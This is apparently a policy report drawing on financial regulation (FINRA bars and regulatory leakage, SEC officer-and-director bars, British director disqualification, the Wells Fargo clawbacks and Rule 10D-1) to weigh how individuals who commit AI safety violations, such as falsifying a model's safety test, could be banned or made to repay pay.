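| Where the person works | No serious record | Serious record |
|---|---|---|
| Still a FINRA broker | 0.36% | 2.00% |
| Left FINRA, now an investment adviser | 0.25% | 2.32% |
| Left FINRA, now sells insurance | 0.24% | 2.64% |

People with a serious record who had moved to insurance offended about a third more often than those who stayed under FINRA. This could be because insurance is supervised more lightly, or because the worst offenders were the most likely to leave. The true gap may be larger, because insurance regulators keep weaker records. Honigsberg and colleagues could obtain misconduct data from only thirteen states, and found only three states whose ordinary licence search showed misconduct.

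Leakage was also much higher among men. About 49% of men who left FINRA with a misconduct record continued in financial services, compared with 29% of women. Part of this difference may exist because employers are more willing to give men a second chance. If so, the same formal sanction would harm women's careers more, and a regulator that wanted equal treatment would also have to look at people's careers after the sanction.

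FINRA has tried to push out risky brokers, but those who leave its oversight can still work under other regulators. In 2018 it proposed stricter rules for brokers with bad records, including heightened supervision for those appealing a disciplinary ruling, and in 2019 it proposed what became Rule 4111. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) found that the proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's oversight, but 98% of them now hold state insurance licences.

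The 2025 study casts doubt on whether brokers who moved to insurance were doing safer work. More than 90% of them kept a licence to sell annuities, retirement products that can carry investment risk. People who had committed misconduct under FINRA also continued to commit more of it in insurance. The proposals may still have protected customers who buy only ordinary shares and funds, but they probably reduced total harm by much less than the number of departures suggests.

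The SEC can keep some barred people from moving into related work by imposing a collateral bar, which excludes them from parts of the securities business where they have never worked. It has no similar power over state insurance licences. The boundary between securities and insurance is partly a result of lobbying. When the SEC tried to regulate annuities linked to a stock index, the insurance industry persuaded Congress to exempt them. AI companies would have similar reasons to seek a narrow definition of frontier work.

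### Whether bars themselves work

Most of this evidence concerns people with misconduct records, only a small fraction of whom are ever barred. The 44% who found new jobs were mostly people FINRA still allowed to work. Those who left FINRA's oversight include many who resigned or changed careers, and the main results don't separate them from people who were barred. The studies therefore show that dismissal and disclosure leave many offenders in finance, but not how much a bar reduces later misconduct compared with a suspension.

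A bar very likely prevents misconduct by the barred person at member firms, because that person cannot legally work at one. The evidence on its total effect is much weaker. A barred broker who moves to insurance may do as much harm there, and a firm that rewards aggressive selling may replace the broker with someone similar. None of these studies measured how much of a barred broker's business a successor continued in the same way.

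There is little evidence on deterrence either, but the chance of a bar seems low. Applying Honigsberg and colleagues' yearly rates to 630,000 brokers, 7% of whom have a record, gives about 3,500 brokers with new misconduct each year. FINRA imposed 187 bars in 2025, or about one for every 19 such brokers. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years, many cases are customer settlements that would never justify a bar, and many bars follow a refusal to cooperate. Still, a broker who weighed the risk as Becker describes would probably expect to keep working after most kinds of misconduct.

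Brokers may still take the risk of a bar seriously. A bar ends a career that may have taken decades to build, and a broker who steals from customers is much more likely to receive one than a broker who sells an unsuitable fund. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar brokers who happened to face stricter or more lenient hearing panels, much as Honigsberg and Jacob did with arbitrators. They would have to follow both groups into insurance and other work. Otherwise a bar could look successful only because another regulator recorded the later offences.

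Tierney defends bars because they remove dishonest people and deter others, and rejects the view that their main purpose is to punish. Courts have not settled whether a bar legally counts as punishment, and the same question arises with bans on company directors.

### A gate, a record and a legal basis

FINRA's system depends first on registration. A firm that employed a barred broker would be breaking the rules, and FINRA would see the person's name on the hiring form. AI development has no equivalent, because the state laws and the FRONTIER Act regulate companies and don't require engineers, evaluators or safety officers to register before working on a frontier model. A barred evaluator could join another company without any regulator noticing. Registering every AI engineer would be excessive, but a register of the people who approve releases or certify safety tests would be much smaller.

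The second requirement is a reliable record. A company hiring a head of safety can ask for references, but a former employer may say little for fear of a lawsuit. An official finding would be easier to trust than a rumour, particularly if the person had a chance to answer the accusation. The register should record what the person did, so that an employer can tell someone who falsified a test from someone who missed an interview. The expungement study also suggests that a regulator should oppose weak requests for deletion, because a private complainant may not do so.

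Finally, the bar needs a basis in law. If AI companies agreed among themselves not to hire people who had broken safety rules, they could violate antitrust law, which can prohibit competitors from jointly excluding someone. The leading securities case is the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in Silver v. New York Stock Exchange. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers, without warning the dealers, explaining the decision or giving them a hearing. The lines were important for getting prices and making trades quickly.

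The Court held that such a boycott would plainly be illegal in an unregulated industry. Securities law gave the exchange some power to discipline people, but that power did not excuse excluding someone without fair procedure. Courts have since judged some joint exclusions more leniently, by weighing their effect on competition. A blacklist shared by the largest AI companies would still be legally risky, because they employ many of the people who can do frontier work. The White House accord would be a weak defence because it isn't a statute. A company acting alone can decide not to hire someone.

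### Whether the AI industry could run its own disciplinary body

Congress could solve the antitrust problem by authorising a private body like FINRA for AI. Member firms fund FINRA through fees, at no direct cost to taxpayers, and their staff bring expertise that a new government agency might lack. That expertise would matter even more in AI, because few outsiders could judge whether an evaluator's mistake was careless or reasonable.

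However, giving a private body power over people's careers raises a constitutional problem. FINRA tried to expel the brokerage firm Alpine Securities through an expedited proceeding, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington blocked this. Two of the three judges found that FINRA was probably using government power without enough government control, since Alpine might go out of business before the SEC reached a decision. They barred FINRA from enforcing any expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it or the deadline for requesting a review had passed.

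The third judge, Justin Walker, would have gone further. Tierney recounts that in July 2023 Walker had already questioned whether FINRA's hearing officers could lawfully use such power at all. The majority did not decide that question, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025. FINRA therefore continues to discipline people, though someone facing an immediate bar might try Alpine's argument. An AI body would be safer from such challenges if a public agency reviewed every bar before it took effect, with a power to temporarily suspend anyone who posed an urgent danger. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would avoid much of this problem because they would assess companies and could not ban anyone from working.

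Treating members fairly would be harder. Small brokerage firms have long complained that FINRA treats them more harshly than large ones. The law firm counted 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, up 27%, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30%. A FINRA spokesperson disputed the law firm's estimate of the longer trend, and small firms may break more rules. But even an unproven suspicion of bias can weaken trust in a body that its own industry helps to run.

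The suspicion would be stronger in AI, where a few companies compete for the same researchers. A hearing panel drawn from those companies would often include a colleague of the accused person, who might want to protect a valuable researcher, or a rival of their employer, who might gain from removing one. Judges from universities or government would have less at stake, and they could call company engineers as witnesses for technical help.

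## Bans on serving as a company director or officer

Governments can also ban a person from running companies, and they don't need a professional register or a body like FINRA to do it. In the United States, this ban is called an officer-and-director bar, and the SEC usually gets it from a federal judge. Directors sit on a company's board and oversee it, while officers are senior managers such as the chief executive and chief financial officer. Britain has a broader ban, called disqualification, that applies to companies of every size.

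A US court can bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as a director or officer if the person's conduct "demonstrates unfitness to serve". The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, quoted that wording from the statute in a 2013 ruling. The statute lets the judge make the bar permanent or temporary and attach conditions. But the bar applies only to companies that must report to the SEC, which are mostly companies whose shares trade on an exchange and some private companies with many shareholders.

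Many bars come from settlements. In July 2026, one defendant accepted a five-year bar and a $236,000 penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026). A defendant can also accept a bar and leave its length to the judge. When Adam Rogas did this in 2024, his lawyers opposed the SEC's request and argued for a bar of no more than five years.

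### Who counts as unfit

Congress enacted the director and officer bar in 1990 and at first required "substantial unfitness". *Unfit for Duty* (Jones, 2014) recounts how judges then adopted six factors proposed by the law professor Jayne Barnard. A judge considers how serious the violation was, whether the person had offended before, what position they held, how knowingly they acted, how much they stood to gain and how likely they are to offend again.

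In the leading case, SEC v. Patel (1995), the misconduct resembled an AI safety violation. Ratilal Patel, the founder of a drug company, falsified documents that the Food and Drug Administration required about the composition of its products. He also sold 75,000 of his shares before anyone discovered the falsification, according to Quimbee's *SEC v. Patel*. The trial judge banned Patel for life. The appeals court endorsed the six factors but overturned the ban because the judge had not considered whether a shorter ban, or one limited to a single industry, would be enough.

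The SEC could seek this bar because Patel had traded on what he knew, not because he had misled a safety regulator. An AI executive who falsified a test for dangerous capabilities would face the same bar only if the conduct also amounted to securities fraud. Fraud might not be hard to show if the company had told investors that its models passed the test, but the SEC might have no case if the company had told them nothing about safety.

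Jones argues that the six factors give judges little guidance because no rule sets how much each one counts. In a related case, a judge declined to impose a lifetime bar on a drug executive who had bribed FDA officials and traded on inside information, partly because he had no earlier securities violations. In another, the judge called a bank director who had pleaded guilty to insider trading "a talented executive" and banned him permanently, but only from banks and other financial institutions. For AI safety violations, a ban limited to the AI industry might be suitable, since someone who hid a model's dangers could probably run a furniture company without much risk to the public.

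The SEC objected that judges too readily assumed that first offenders wouldn't reoffend. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress lowered the test to "unfitness" in 2002 and let the SEC impose bars in its own proceedings. The change seems to have made less difference than the SEC hoped. Courts kept using the six factors, and the Second Circuit approved their use again when it upheld a ten-year bar for insider trading (Justia's summary of *SEC v. Bankosky*, 2013). Jones also found that the SEC rarely imposed bars itself, possibly because serious cases also needed other court orders.

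A clean record would be even less reassuring in AI, where few people will have a history of safety violations because most of the relevant laws are new. If a second violation could be catastrophic, even a small chance of one might justify a long ban.

### Disqualification in Britain

Britain's Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 lets courts ban people who haven't committed securities fraud. The Insolvency Service, a government agency, brings most cases against people whose conduct at a failed company showed they were unfit to manage one. A court can also disqualify someone convicted of a serious offence connected with running a company or, after an official investigation, someone whose disqualification would be in the public interest.

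A ban for unfit conduct at a failed company lasts two to 15 years. A director can avoid a trial by signing an undertaking, a promise that has the same legal effect as a court order. The ban also covers forming, promoting or managing a company, as *More than 1,000 company directors disqualified last year* explains, so a disqualified person can't give up the title of director and keep running the company. Breaching the ban is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, and it can make the person liable for the company's debts.

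Britain disqualified 1,222 people as company directors in the year to March 2024, 1,037 the next year and 1,158 the year after (Mather, 2026, *What the latest Insolvency Service enforcement statistics show us*). Before a small revision, the Insolvency Service (2026) counted 1,153 disqualifications for the latest year, with an average ban of 8.1 years. Of these, 1,044 concerned failed companies, and nearly three-quarters of that group involved allegations of abusing COVID-19 support schemes. The agency also obtained 125 compensation orders and undertakings, averaging about £36,000.

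These sums suggest that the system mostly deals with small businesses. A frontier developer could skip a safety test and remain solvent for years. The main ground for disqualification would then not apply, and the agency would have to rely on a conviction or the public interest, which together accounted for only 109 cases.

It is also unclear how well the ban works. The agency's criminal investigations led to 77 convictions in the latest year, but its figures don't separate people who acted as directors while disqualified from those who committed other crimes. They also don't show how many disqualified directors later caused another company to fail, perhaps by running it through a relative. Without that information, the number of bans is weak evidence of how much harm they prevent.

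### Two technology founders

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a company that claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. In March 2018 she settled SEC charges that she had misled investors about the technology. She accepted a ten-year bar on serving as an officer or director of a public company, paid $500,000 and gave up voting control of Theranos. Theranos was private, so the bar did not remove her, and she remained chief executive until June, when prosecutors announced criminal charges. Losing voting control may have mattered more at first, because other people could then replace her.

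The SEC sued Elon Musk in September 2018 over a tweet claiming that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. It asked the court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Two days later the two sides settled. Musk had to step down as chairman for at least three years but stayed on as chief executive. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Tesla agreed to add two independent directors.

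The settlement changed who oversaw Musk but left him running the company day to day. Removing him completely might have hurt the shareholders the SEC was supposed to protect, since many of them had bought shares because of him. A regulator would face the same problem with an AI founder whom investors considered irreplaceable. But the public, unlike the shareholders, has no financial stake in keeping a reckless founder in charge, so an AI regulator should give less weight to possible harm to shareholders.

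Both cases also show that an executive under the American bar, which covers only public companies, could still run a private AI developer, even one that trains the most capable models. British disqualification would prevent that at a British company.

Neither country's ban is well suited to the technical staff who might commit a safety violation. An engineer who switches off a safeguard, or an evaluator who falsifies a test, usually isn't a director or officer. SEC rules count vice-presidents as officers, so a banned research head with that title might have to give it up, but could perhaps keep doing the same experiments under another title. Britain's ban on managing a company might cover someone who runs a large research division, though probably not a senior scientist who designs training runs but has no say over the business.

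### What happens to executives after misconduct

Executives may lose their jobs even if they are not barred from serving. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) tracked all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Department of Justice identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Dismissal was more likely when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against 28% of the 2,206.

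Later evidence is less encouraging. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) studied serious cases after 2003 and found that companies fired only 39% of the executives involved. Of those fired, 64% found new jobs, usually at small private companies. So about 14 of every 100 executives were fired and did not find new work. The brokers in the previous section fared worse, with about 28 in 100 leaving finance.

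The fall from 93% to 39% doesn't show that companies became more lenient, because the two studies covered different kinds of cases. Karpoff and colleagues looked only at people the government had named. Most of the cases that Amiram and colleagues studied were shareholder lawsuits or corrections to accounts, in which a regulator may not have blamed anyone. Amiram and colleagues also left out executives under investigation by the Department of Justice, who would have been more likely to lose their jobs. Together the studies suggest that being named makes people much more likely to lose their jobs, which is a good reason for an AI regulator to publish findings about individuals.

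Amiram and colleagues also estimated that executives gained an average of $10 million from misconduct and lost an average of $26.7 million once it was discovered. But about a quarter of the executives gained more than they lost, even after discovery. That share was almost a third where the company had only corrected its accounts, compared with 2.7% where the SEC had taken action. If executives had known their own gains and losses in advance and assumed a 25% chance of discovery, more than half would have expected to profit from misconduct.

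Most of the average cost came from falling share prices and lost earnings. The finance chief of OCZ Technology, for example, lost an estimated $7.1 million on his shares, $404,000 in future pay and $130,000 in fines and repayments. An AI safety violation, however, may not reduce a company's value. Investors punish false accounts because they have overpaid for the shares, but they may not mind that a model was released two months early without a proper test. The share price of a private company also adjusts more slowly. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on investors to impose most of the penalty, as they did in these cases.

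Jones argues that the SEC should seek bars more often, including against outside directors who grossly neglect their duties. Several Enron directors continued to serve on other companies' boards, so damage to their reputations had not kept them out. Jones also doubts that ever-larger fines and longer prison terms deter fraud. Most people obey the law because they think it right, and penalties that seem unfair can weaken that habit. On this view, a bar is a moderate penalty that fits the offence, because it removes directors from the job they did badly without restricting the rest of their lives. An AI company's directors might deserve a bar if they had ignored repeated warnings from the company's own safety staff.

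### Bars that nobody checks

A bar works only if someone notices violations. The SEC asked for 51 bars in 2001 and 170 in 2003, but had no systematic way of tracking the people it had barred, according to a former SEC official quoted by CFO (2004), a magazine for finance executives. Marlen Johnson accepted a bar in 1996 after the SEC charged him with manipulating a share price. He later became president of a public company and signed at least four of its reports to the SEC under his own name. The SEC took at least a year to find out, and did so only through an outside tip.

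Comparing the names on company filings with a list of barred people would be easy and would have caught Johnson, but it would miss someone who avoids a formal title. In December 2025 the SEC accused three former executives of a public company of fraud, alleging among other things that the company had hidden its co-founder's role in running it. In 2020 a court had banned the co-founder from executive positions at public companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup December 2025* (2026).

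The same thing could happen at an AI company, where a barred founder might become an "adviser" and still decide when to release models. A ban should therefore name the decisions a person may not make, such as approving a release or overruling a safety team, as well as the titles they may not hold. Inspectors could then use emails and meeting records to check who made those decisions. Employees would also need a safe way to report a barred colleague who still gives orders.

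### Protection or punishment

American law treats protective measures differently from punishments, although a ban is often both. How a court classifies a ban can affect how long a regulator has to bring a case, whether prosecutors can charge the same person later and whether a jury has to hear the evidence.

Courts have long expected the SEC to justify its harshest bans as protection for investors. In Steadman v. SEC (1979), a federal appeals court reviewed an order excluding a mutual fund manager from the industry and held that the SEC had to explain why a lighter sanction wouldn't protect investors. The Supreme Court later upheld the decision on a different point, ruling that the SEC needs to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities.

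In Hudson v. United States (1997), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of three bankers over improper loans for which a banking regulator had already fined them and banned them from the industry. The Court held that this was not a second punishment for one offence, because Congress had intended the fines and bans to be civil, and bans of this kind had not historically counted as punishment. It accepted that they might deter people, but said that this did not make them criminal. An AI regulator could therefore probably ban a manager without preventing a later prosecution.

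Kokesh v. SEC (2017) made the position less certain. The Court held that disgorgement, an order to give up the profits of a violation, was a penalty subject to a five-year time limit, partly because the SEC used these orders to deter people. A few months later, the federal appeals court in Washington told the SEC to reconsider, in light of Kokesh, FINRA's permanent bar on John Saad for false expense claims. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, argued that a bar was now plainly a punishment. The SEC concluded that Saad's bar still protected investors, and in 2020 the same court upheld it and found that Kokesh made no difference.

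The Supreme Court then ruled in SEC v. Jarkesy (2024) that the SEC must go to federal court, where the defendant can have a jury, if it wants a civil penalty for fraud. The Court reasoned that such penalties exist to punish and that the claim closely resembled a common-law action for fraud. The law firm Troutman notes that the Court did not rule on the industry bar that the SEC had also imposed on Jarkesy. A legal analysis on JD Supra classes officer-and-director bars as equitable remedies, which judges have traditionally ordered without a jury.

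Lower courts have since had to decide what this means for bans. Michael and David Sztrom, a father and son who gave investment advice, settled an SEC fraud case in 2022 for $25,000 each. The SEC then opened an in-house proceeding that could bar them from the securities industry. In *Sztrom v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a federal district judge in Washington let the proceeding continue. He reasoned that deciding whether a professional ban is in the public interest is unlike anything the common-law courts did. He did not decide whether the Sztroms had a right to a jury, since only an appeals court could hear that claim. They have appealed, according to Venable's *Federal Court Upholds SEC's Ability to Pursue Industry Bars* (2026).

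A different appeals court sounded more sceptical in June 2026. FINRA had barred Eric Smith for fraud and ordered him to repay $130,000. The court rejected his claim to a jury because he hadn't raised it with the SEC, but two of the three judges said he might well have been entitled to one. The opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *Smith v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission*, relies mainly on the repayment order and contains little about the bar. One of the two, Judge Eric Murphy, also questioned whether Congress can make people give up a jury to work as brokers, and cited an English case from 1614 on the freedom to practise a lawful trade. The third judge thought the court should not have discussed the jury question.

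Whether an AI agency could penalise people without going to court would probably depend on what the law punished. Some courts ask whether a claim repackages an old one such as fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026). One of these courts let the aviation regulator fine a company on its own authority for breaking detailed rules on transporting hazardous materials, which the court compared to a building code. By that reasoning, an AI agency could perhaps penalise an engineer on its own authority for failing to encrypt a model's files as a rule required. It would have more trouble penalising an executive for lying about a safety test, because that accusation closely resembles fraud.

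Other courts ask whether government agencies have historically handled such cases without the courts. The appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states used this test to let a banking regulator fine two bank officers, after tracing the government's control of banks back more than a century. AI regulation has no such history. In March 2026 the same court went further and held that even an order to stop deceptive advertising, which involves no fine, had to come from a court. If other judges follow that ruling, an AI agency might have to ask a judge for a ban, even if no jury were needed. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case about farm workers' contracts that may settle which approach is right.

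Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by letting an accused person move the case to a federal court, an option the Congressional Research Service describes. Someone facing a career-ending ban might prefer a jury, but the agency's quicker and cheaper hearing might be acceptable for a six-month ban. Because a trial can take years, the agency would also need the temporary suspension power discussed in the previous section.

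## Clawbacks and the Wells Fargo case

A company can cancel an executive's unpaid shares without first going to court if the executive's contract allows it. The board of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, did this on a large scale after branch staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Regulators then tried to fine and ban the executives, and closed their last case in October 2025.

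### What Wells Fargo paid its staff to do

Branch bankers at Wells Fargo earned bonuses for the number of products they sold. In early 2012, about nine qualifying sales a day earned a banker $250 a quarter, 11 earned $500 and 13 earned $800, according to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with a law firm. Senior managers set sales goals that they expected only half of the regions to meet. Some bankers opened accounts without permission and moved customers' money into them to make the accounts look genuine. A consultant later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that customers might not have authorised.

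Fear may have driven the misconduct more than bonuses did. Staff who broke the rules mostly blamed pressure from their managers, and many believed they could lose their job for missing a goal. The bank fired about 5,300 people for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016 but kept the goals, so their successors faced the same pressure. In 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the bank was firing about 1% of its branch workforce each year for sales misconduct. He took this to mean that the other 99% were following the rules, although the figure counted only people who had been caught. An AI company could make the same mistake if it fired engineers for skipping safety tests but kept launch dates that left no time for testing.

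Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch division from 2007, wrote in a 2004 email to Stumpf that a bank that rewarded staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". That email makes it harder to treat the later failure as an honest error.

### What the board took back

| Date of decision | Executive | What the board took | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2016 | Tolstedt | Unvested shares | $19 million | Forfeiture |
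| Late September 2016 | Stumpf | Unvested shares | $41 million | Forfeiture |
| 7 April 2017 | Tolstedt | Unused stock options | $47.3 million | Forfeiture |
| 7 April 2017 | Stumpf | Shares paid out in March 2016 | $28 million | Clawback |

About $107 million of the $135 million was forfeiture, because the bank had never handed it over, although Wells Fargo's press release (2017) described all of it as "clawing back" pay. Tolstedt's options are a borderline case because they had vested, giving her the right to buy shares at a fixed price, but she had not exercised them. The bank could still cancel them because the board decided that it had had cause to dismiss her. Only Stumpf's $28 million had to be recovered from someone who had already received it, just a year earlier.

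The board also cut the pay of eight other senior executives by about $32 million, and its total penalties came to more than $180 million. It dismissed four managers in February 2017 but treated others more leniently because they had made reasonable efforts to challenge the sales goals. An AI company's board could be similarly lenient with a manager who had objected to an unsafe release, which would give staff a financial reason to object in writing.

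The board made the first forfeitures less than a month after the bank's settlements with regulators on 8 September 2016, whereas the banking regulator took more than three years to fine any of the executives. But the board acted twelve years after an internal investigator had warned that cases of sales manipulation were rising, from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The directors learned only from the 2016 settlements how many people the bank had fired. A board can't punish misconduct that managers hide from it, and it may not want to punish managers whose strategy it approved.

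### Fines and lifetime bans

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can ban a person from banking through a prohibition order. Federal law sets three conditions. The person must have broken the law, engaged in unsafe banking or breached a duty to the bank. The conduct must have harmed the bank or its depositors, or benefited the person. The person must also have acted dishonestly or shown wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety, which generally excludes an isolated careless mistake. The ban covers all federally insured banks and lasts for life unless regulators lift it, and violating it is a crime.

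The OCC (2020) banned Stumpf and fined him $17.5 million in a settlement that took account of the pay he had already lost. It announced charges against five other executives on the same day. The OCC (2023) later banned Tolstedt and fined her $17 million. The SEC fined Stumpf $2.5 million and Tolstedt $3 million over misleading statements to investors about the bank's sales. Both had left the bank in 2016, and Stumpf had retired, so the bans probably cost them little pay.

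Tolstedt also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. In a memo she knew would reach the OCC, she had omitted that 1,000 to 1,200 employees a year were being fired or resigning during investigations. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison, but the judge imposed three years of probation, including six months of home confinement. According to American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal*, the judge said deterrence works better when the authorities hold as many culpable people accountable as possible. Tolstedt was the only executive prosecutors had charged.

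Tolstedt nevertheless lost a great deal of money, about three-quarters of it to her employer. The bank took back roughly $65 million and regulators collected more than $21 million, out of career pay that prosecutors put at more than $100 million, though the comparison is rough because share values changed over time.

The five cases that the OCC opened in January 2020 ended very differently.

| Executive | Role | Fine the OCC first sought | Final fine | Final ban |
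|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of branch banking | $25 million | $17 million | Yes |
| James Strother | General counsel | $5 million | $3.5 million | No |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Risk officer for branch banking | $5 million | $0 | No |
| David Julian | Chief auditor | $2 million | $100,000 | No |
| Paul McLinko | Audit director | $500,000 | $50,000 | No |

Russ Anderson, Julian and McLinko contested their cases in a long hearing before an in-house OCC judge. In January 2025 the head of the OCC ordered them to pay $18.5 million in total and banned Russ Anderson from banking. All three appealed to federal courts, and the OCC (2025) settled with the two auditors, Julian and McLinko, that April. By the end of the year the agency had accepted less than 1% of the $18.5 million and withdrawn the ban.

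American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that the in-house judge, since retired, speculated that the OCC expected to lose on appeal. The Supreme Court's Jarkesy ruling had by then cast doubt on fines that agencies impose without a jury. Russ Anderson denied the charges, and her lawyers said the OCC's case had never had merit. Whoever was right, the penalties collapsed for the people whose job was to catch misconduct. To penalize their closest equivalents at an AI company, the safety officer and the evaluator, a regulator would need a procedure that could survive an appeal.

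The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) left Russ Anderson with one practical restriction. Before accepting a job at a bank, she must give its president or chief executive a copy of the order and then confirm to the OCC that she has done so. She was 67 and had retired, so the restriction will probably never affect her. With a younger person, employers could learn about past conduct through this kind of duty, without a public register or a ban.

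Wells Fargo's insurance paid for the defence of these three executives, which American Banker estimates cost many tens of millions of dollars and possibly more than $100 million. The OCC collected about $43 million in fines from all 11 executives it pursued. Insurance protects innocent people from ruinous legal bills, but it also lets a wealthy defendant outlast a regulator.

### When the law requires repayment

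Wells Fargo's board relied on the bank's own policies and contracts to claw back pay. American law requires companies to recover pay in much narrower circumstances. British banking rules are broader than American law.

| Rule | Trigger | Whose pay | Period | Personal fault needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 304 (2002) | Accounting restatement caused by misconduct | Chief executive and finance chief | 12 months after the false accounts came out | No, someone else's misconduct is enough |
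| SEC Rule 10D-1 (2022) | Accounting restatement for any material error | All executive officers, including former ones | Three financial years before the restatement | No |
| British banking rules | Misbehaviour, material error or a serious failure of risk management | Senior managers and others who take major risks | At least seven years from the award | Usually some responsibility |

A restatement is a formal correction of a company's published accounts. Under section 304, the chief executive and finance chief must repay all bonuses and share awards from the 12 months after the faulty accounts appeared, and any profit from selling the company's shares in that period. Only the SEC can enforce the section.

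Rule 10D-1 makes the company recover the money, or its stock exchange can delist it. The company works out what each executive received because of financial results or the share price, recalculates that pay using the corrected accounts, and recovers the difference. If a finance chief received a $3 million bonus but would have received only $2 million based on the corrected profit, the finance chief owes $1 million, even if a junior accountant made the error and the finance chief has already paid half of the money in tax. The company may not reimburse the executive or pay for insurance against the loss.

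That ban on reimbursement prevents the cost-shifting that Polinsky and Shavell described. But both American rules apply only when a company restates its accounts. The scandal did not lead Wells Fargo to do so, so neither rule would have forced Stumpf or Tolstedt to repay anything.

In Britain, large banks must defer at least 40% of a senior manager's bonus, and more of the largest bonuses, and must pay much of the bonus in shares. Under rules from the mid-2010s, a senior manager could wait seven years for the last instalment. In October 2025 regulators roughly halved the wait, partly to help London compete for staff. The bank can cancel deferred pay, a form of forfeiture that British rules call malus. It can also claw back money it has already paid, and an unfinished investigation can extend the clawback period for senior managers to ten years. Neither step requires the bank to have misstated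 its accounts, so a similar rule could cover an AI executive who ignored a failed safety test.

### How clawbacks change behaviour

Many American companies adopted clawbacks before Rule 10D-1 required them, so researchers could compare them with similar companies that had not. *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin, 2013) found that financial reporting improved after adoption. Companies became less likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, a common sign of manipulation. Investors also reacted more strongly to the companies' profit announcements, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

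But executives may have switched to another kind of manipulation. Chan and colleagues (2015) studied two ways of raising reported profit. One is to change accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, which can lead to a restatement. The other is to change the business itself, for example by cutting research spending just before the end of the year. After companies adopted clawbacks, they relied less on accounting estimates and more on changes to the business. The second method can do more damage, because the company loses the research as well as misleading its investors.

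The same could happen in AI if a clawback covered only failed tests. An executive might avoid triggering the clause by skipping the tests most likely to find a problem or by choosing easier versions. A safety clause should therefore also cover the deliberate avoidance of required tests.

*Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko et al., 2023) linked clawbacks to lower risk-taking by companies. Shareholders may object if this means giving up profitable projects, but the public may well want a frontier developer to take fewer risks. Clawbacks could also make an executive too cautious about releasing a useful safety tool.

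None of these studies measured physical safety. Companies also chose whether to adopt a clawback, and those that did may have been improving their controls anyway. The research gives reasonable evidence that executives respond to the exact wording of a clawback, but much weaker evidence about what a safety clawback would achieve.

### Pay at AI companies

Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq in October 2026, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November. Listed companies must adopt a Rule 10D-1 clawback policy, but a safety violation alone wouldn't trigger it. If an executive hid a failed test and the model then earned $1 billion, the accounts could still record that revenue correctly, leaving nothing to restate.

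Even after a restatement, Rule 10D-1 might not cover much of the pay of Anthropic's executives. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $18 million for 2025 and the president, Daniela Amodei, received $16.4 million. Most of Dario Amodei's pay was shares and options. The board has promised both of them more share units, some of which depend on their staying at the company and some on the listing. The rule doesn't cover shares that a person earns just by staying, and it probably doesn't cover shares that depend only on completing a listing, since neither condition is a financial result.

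*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an indemnification agreement, equity plans and severance terms among the contracts filed with Anthropic's IPO registration. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law generally lets a company cover the legal costs and liabilities of managers who acted in good faith. A safety clawback would therefore need its own ban on reimbursement, like the one in Rule 10D-1, or the company could reimburse managers for the money it recovered from them.

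Anthropic has a new class of employee voting stock that disappears if its holder joins a competitor. The shares carry no financial rights, so the employee loses a vote but no money. The clause is still a precedent for tying shares to conduct, and a company could write a similar one for safety violations.

Someone also has to enforce the clause against the founders. Anthropic's seven founders will together control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, but a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. Directors chosen by the trust would be better placed to cancel a founder's shares than directors whom the founder could replace.

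Companies could also misuse the power to claw back pay. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the vested equity of former employees who criticised the company. It dropped those terms after they became public. A clawback clause for safety violations should expressly protect people who report them, since those people may be the only ones who know about the violations.

### A safety clause in numbers

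Suppose an AI executive receives $100 million in shares that vest in four equal parts, one at the end of each year, and the share price stays constant. The company hands over 60% of each part when it vests and holds the rest for three more years. If the executive commits a safety violation in the first year, the amount the company can cancel depends on when the violation is discovered.

| Violation surfaces at the end of | Not yet vested | Vested but held back | Already handed over |
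|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Year 4 | $0 | $30 million | $70 million |
| Year 6 | $0 | $10 million | $90 million |

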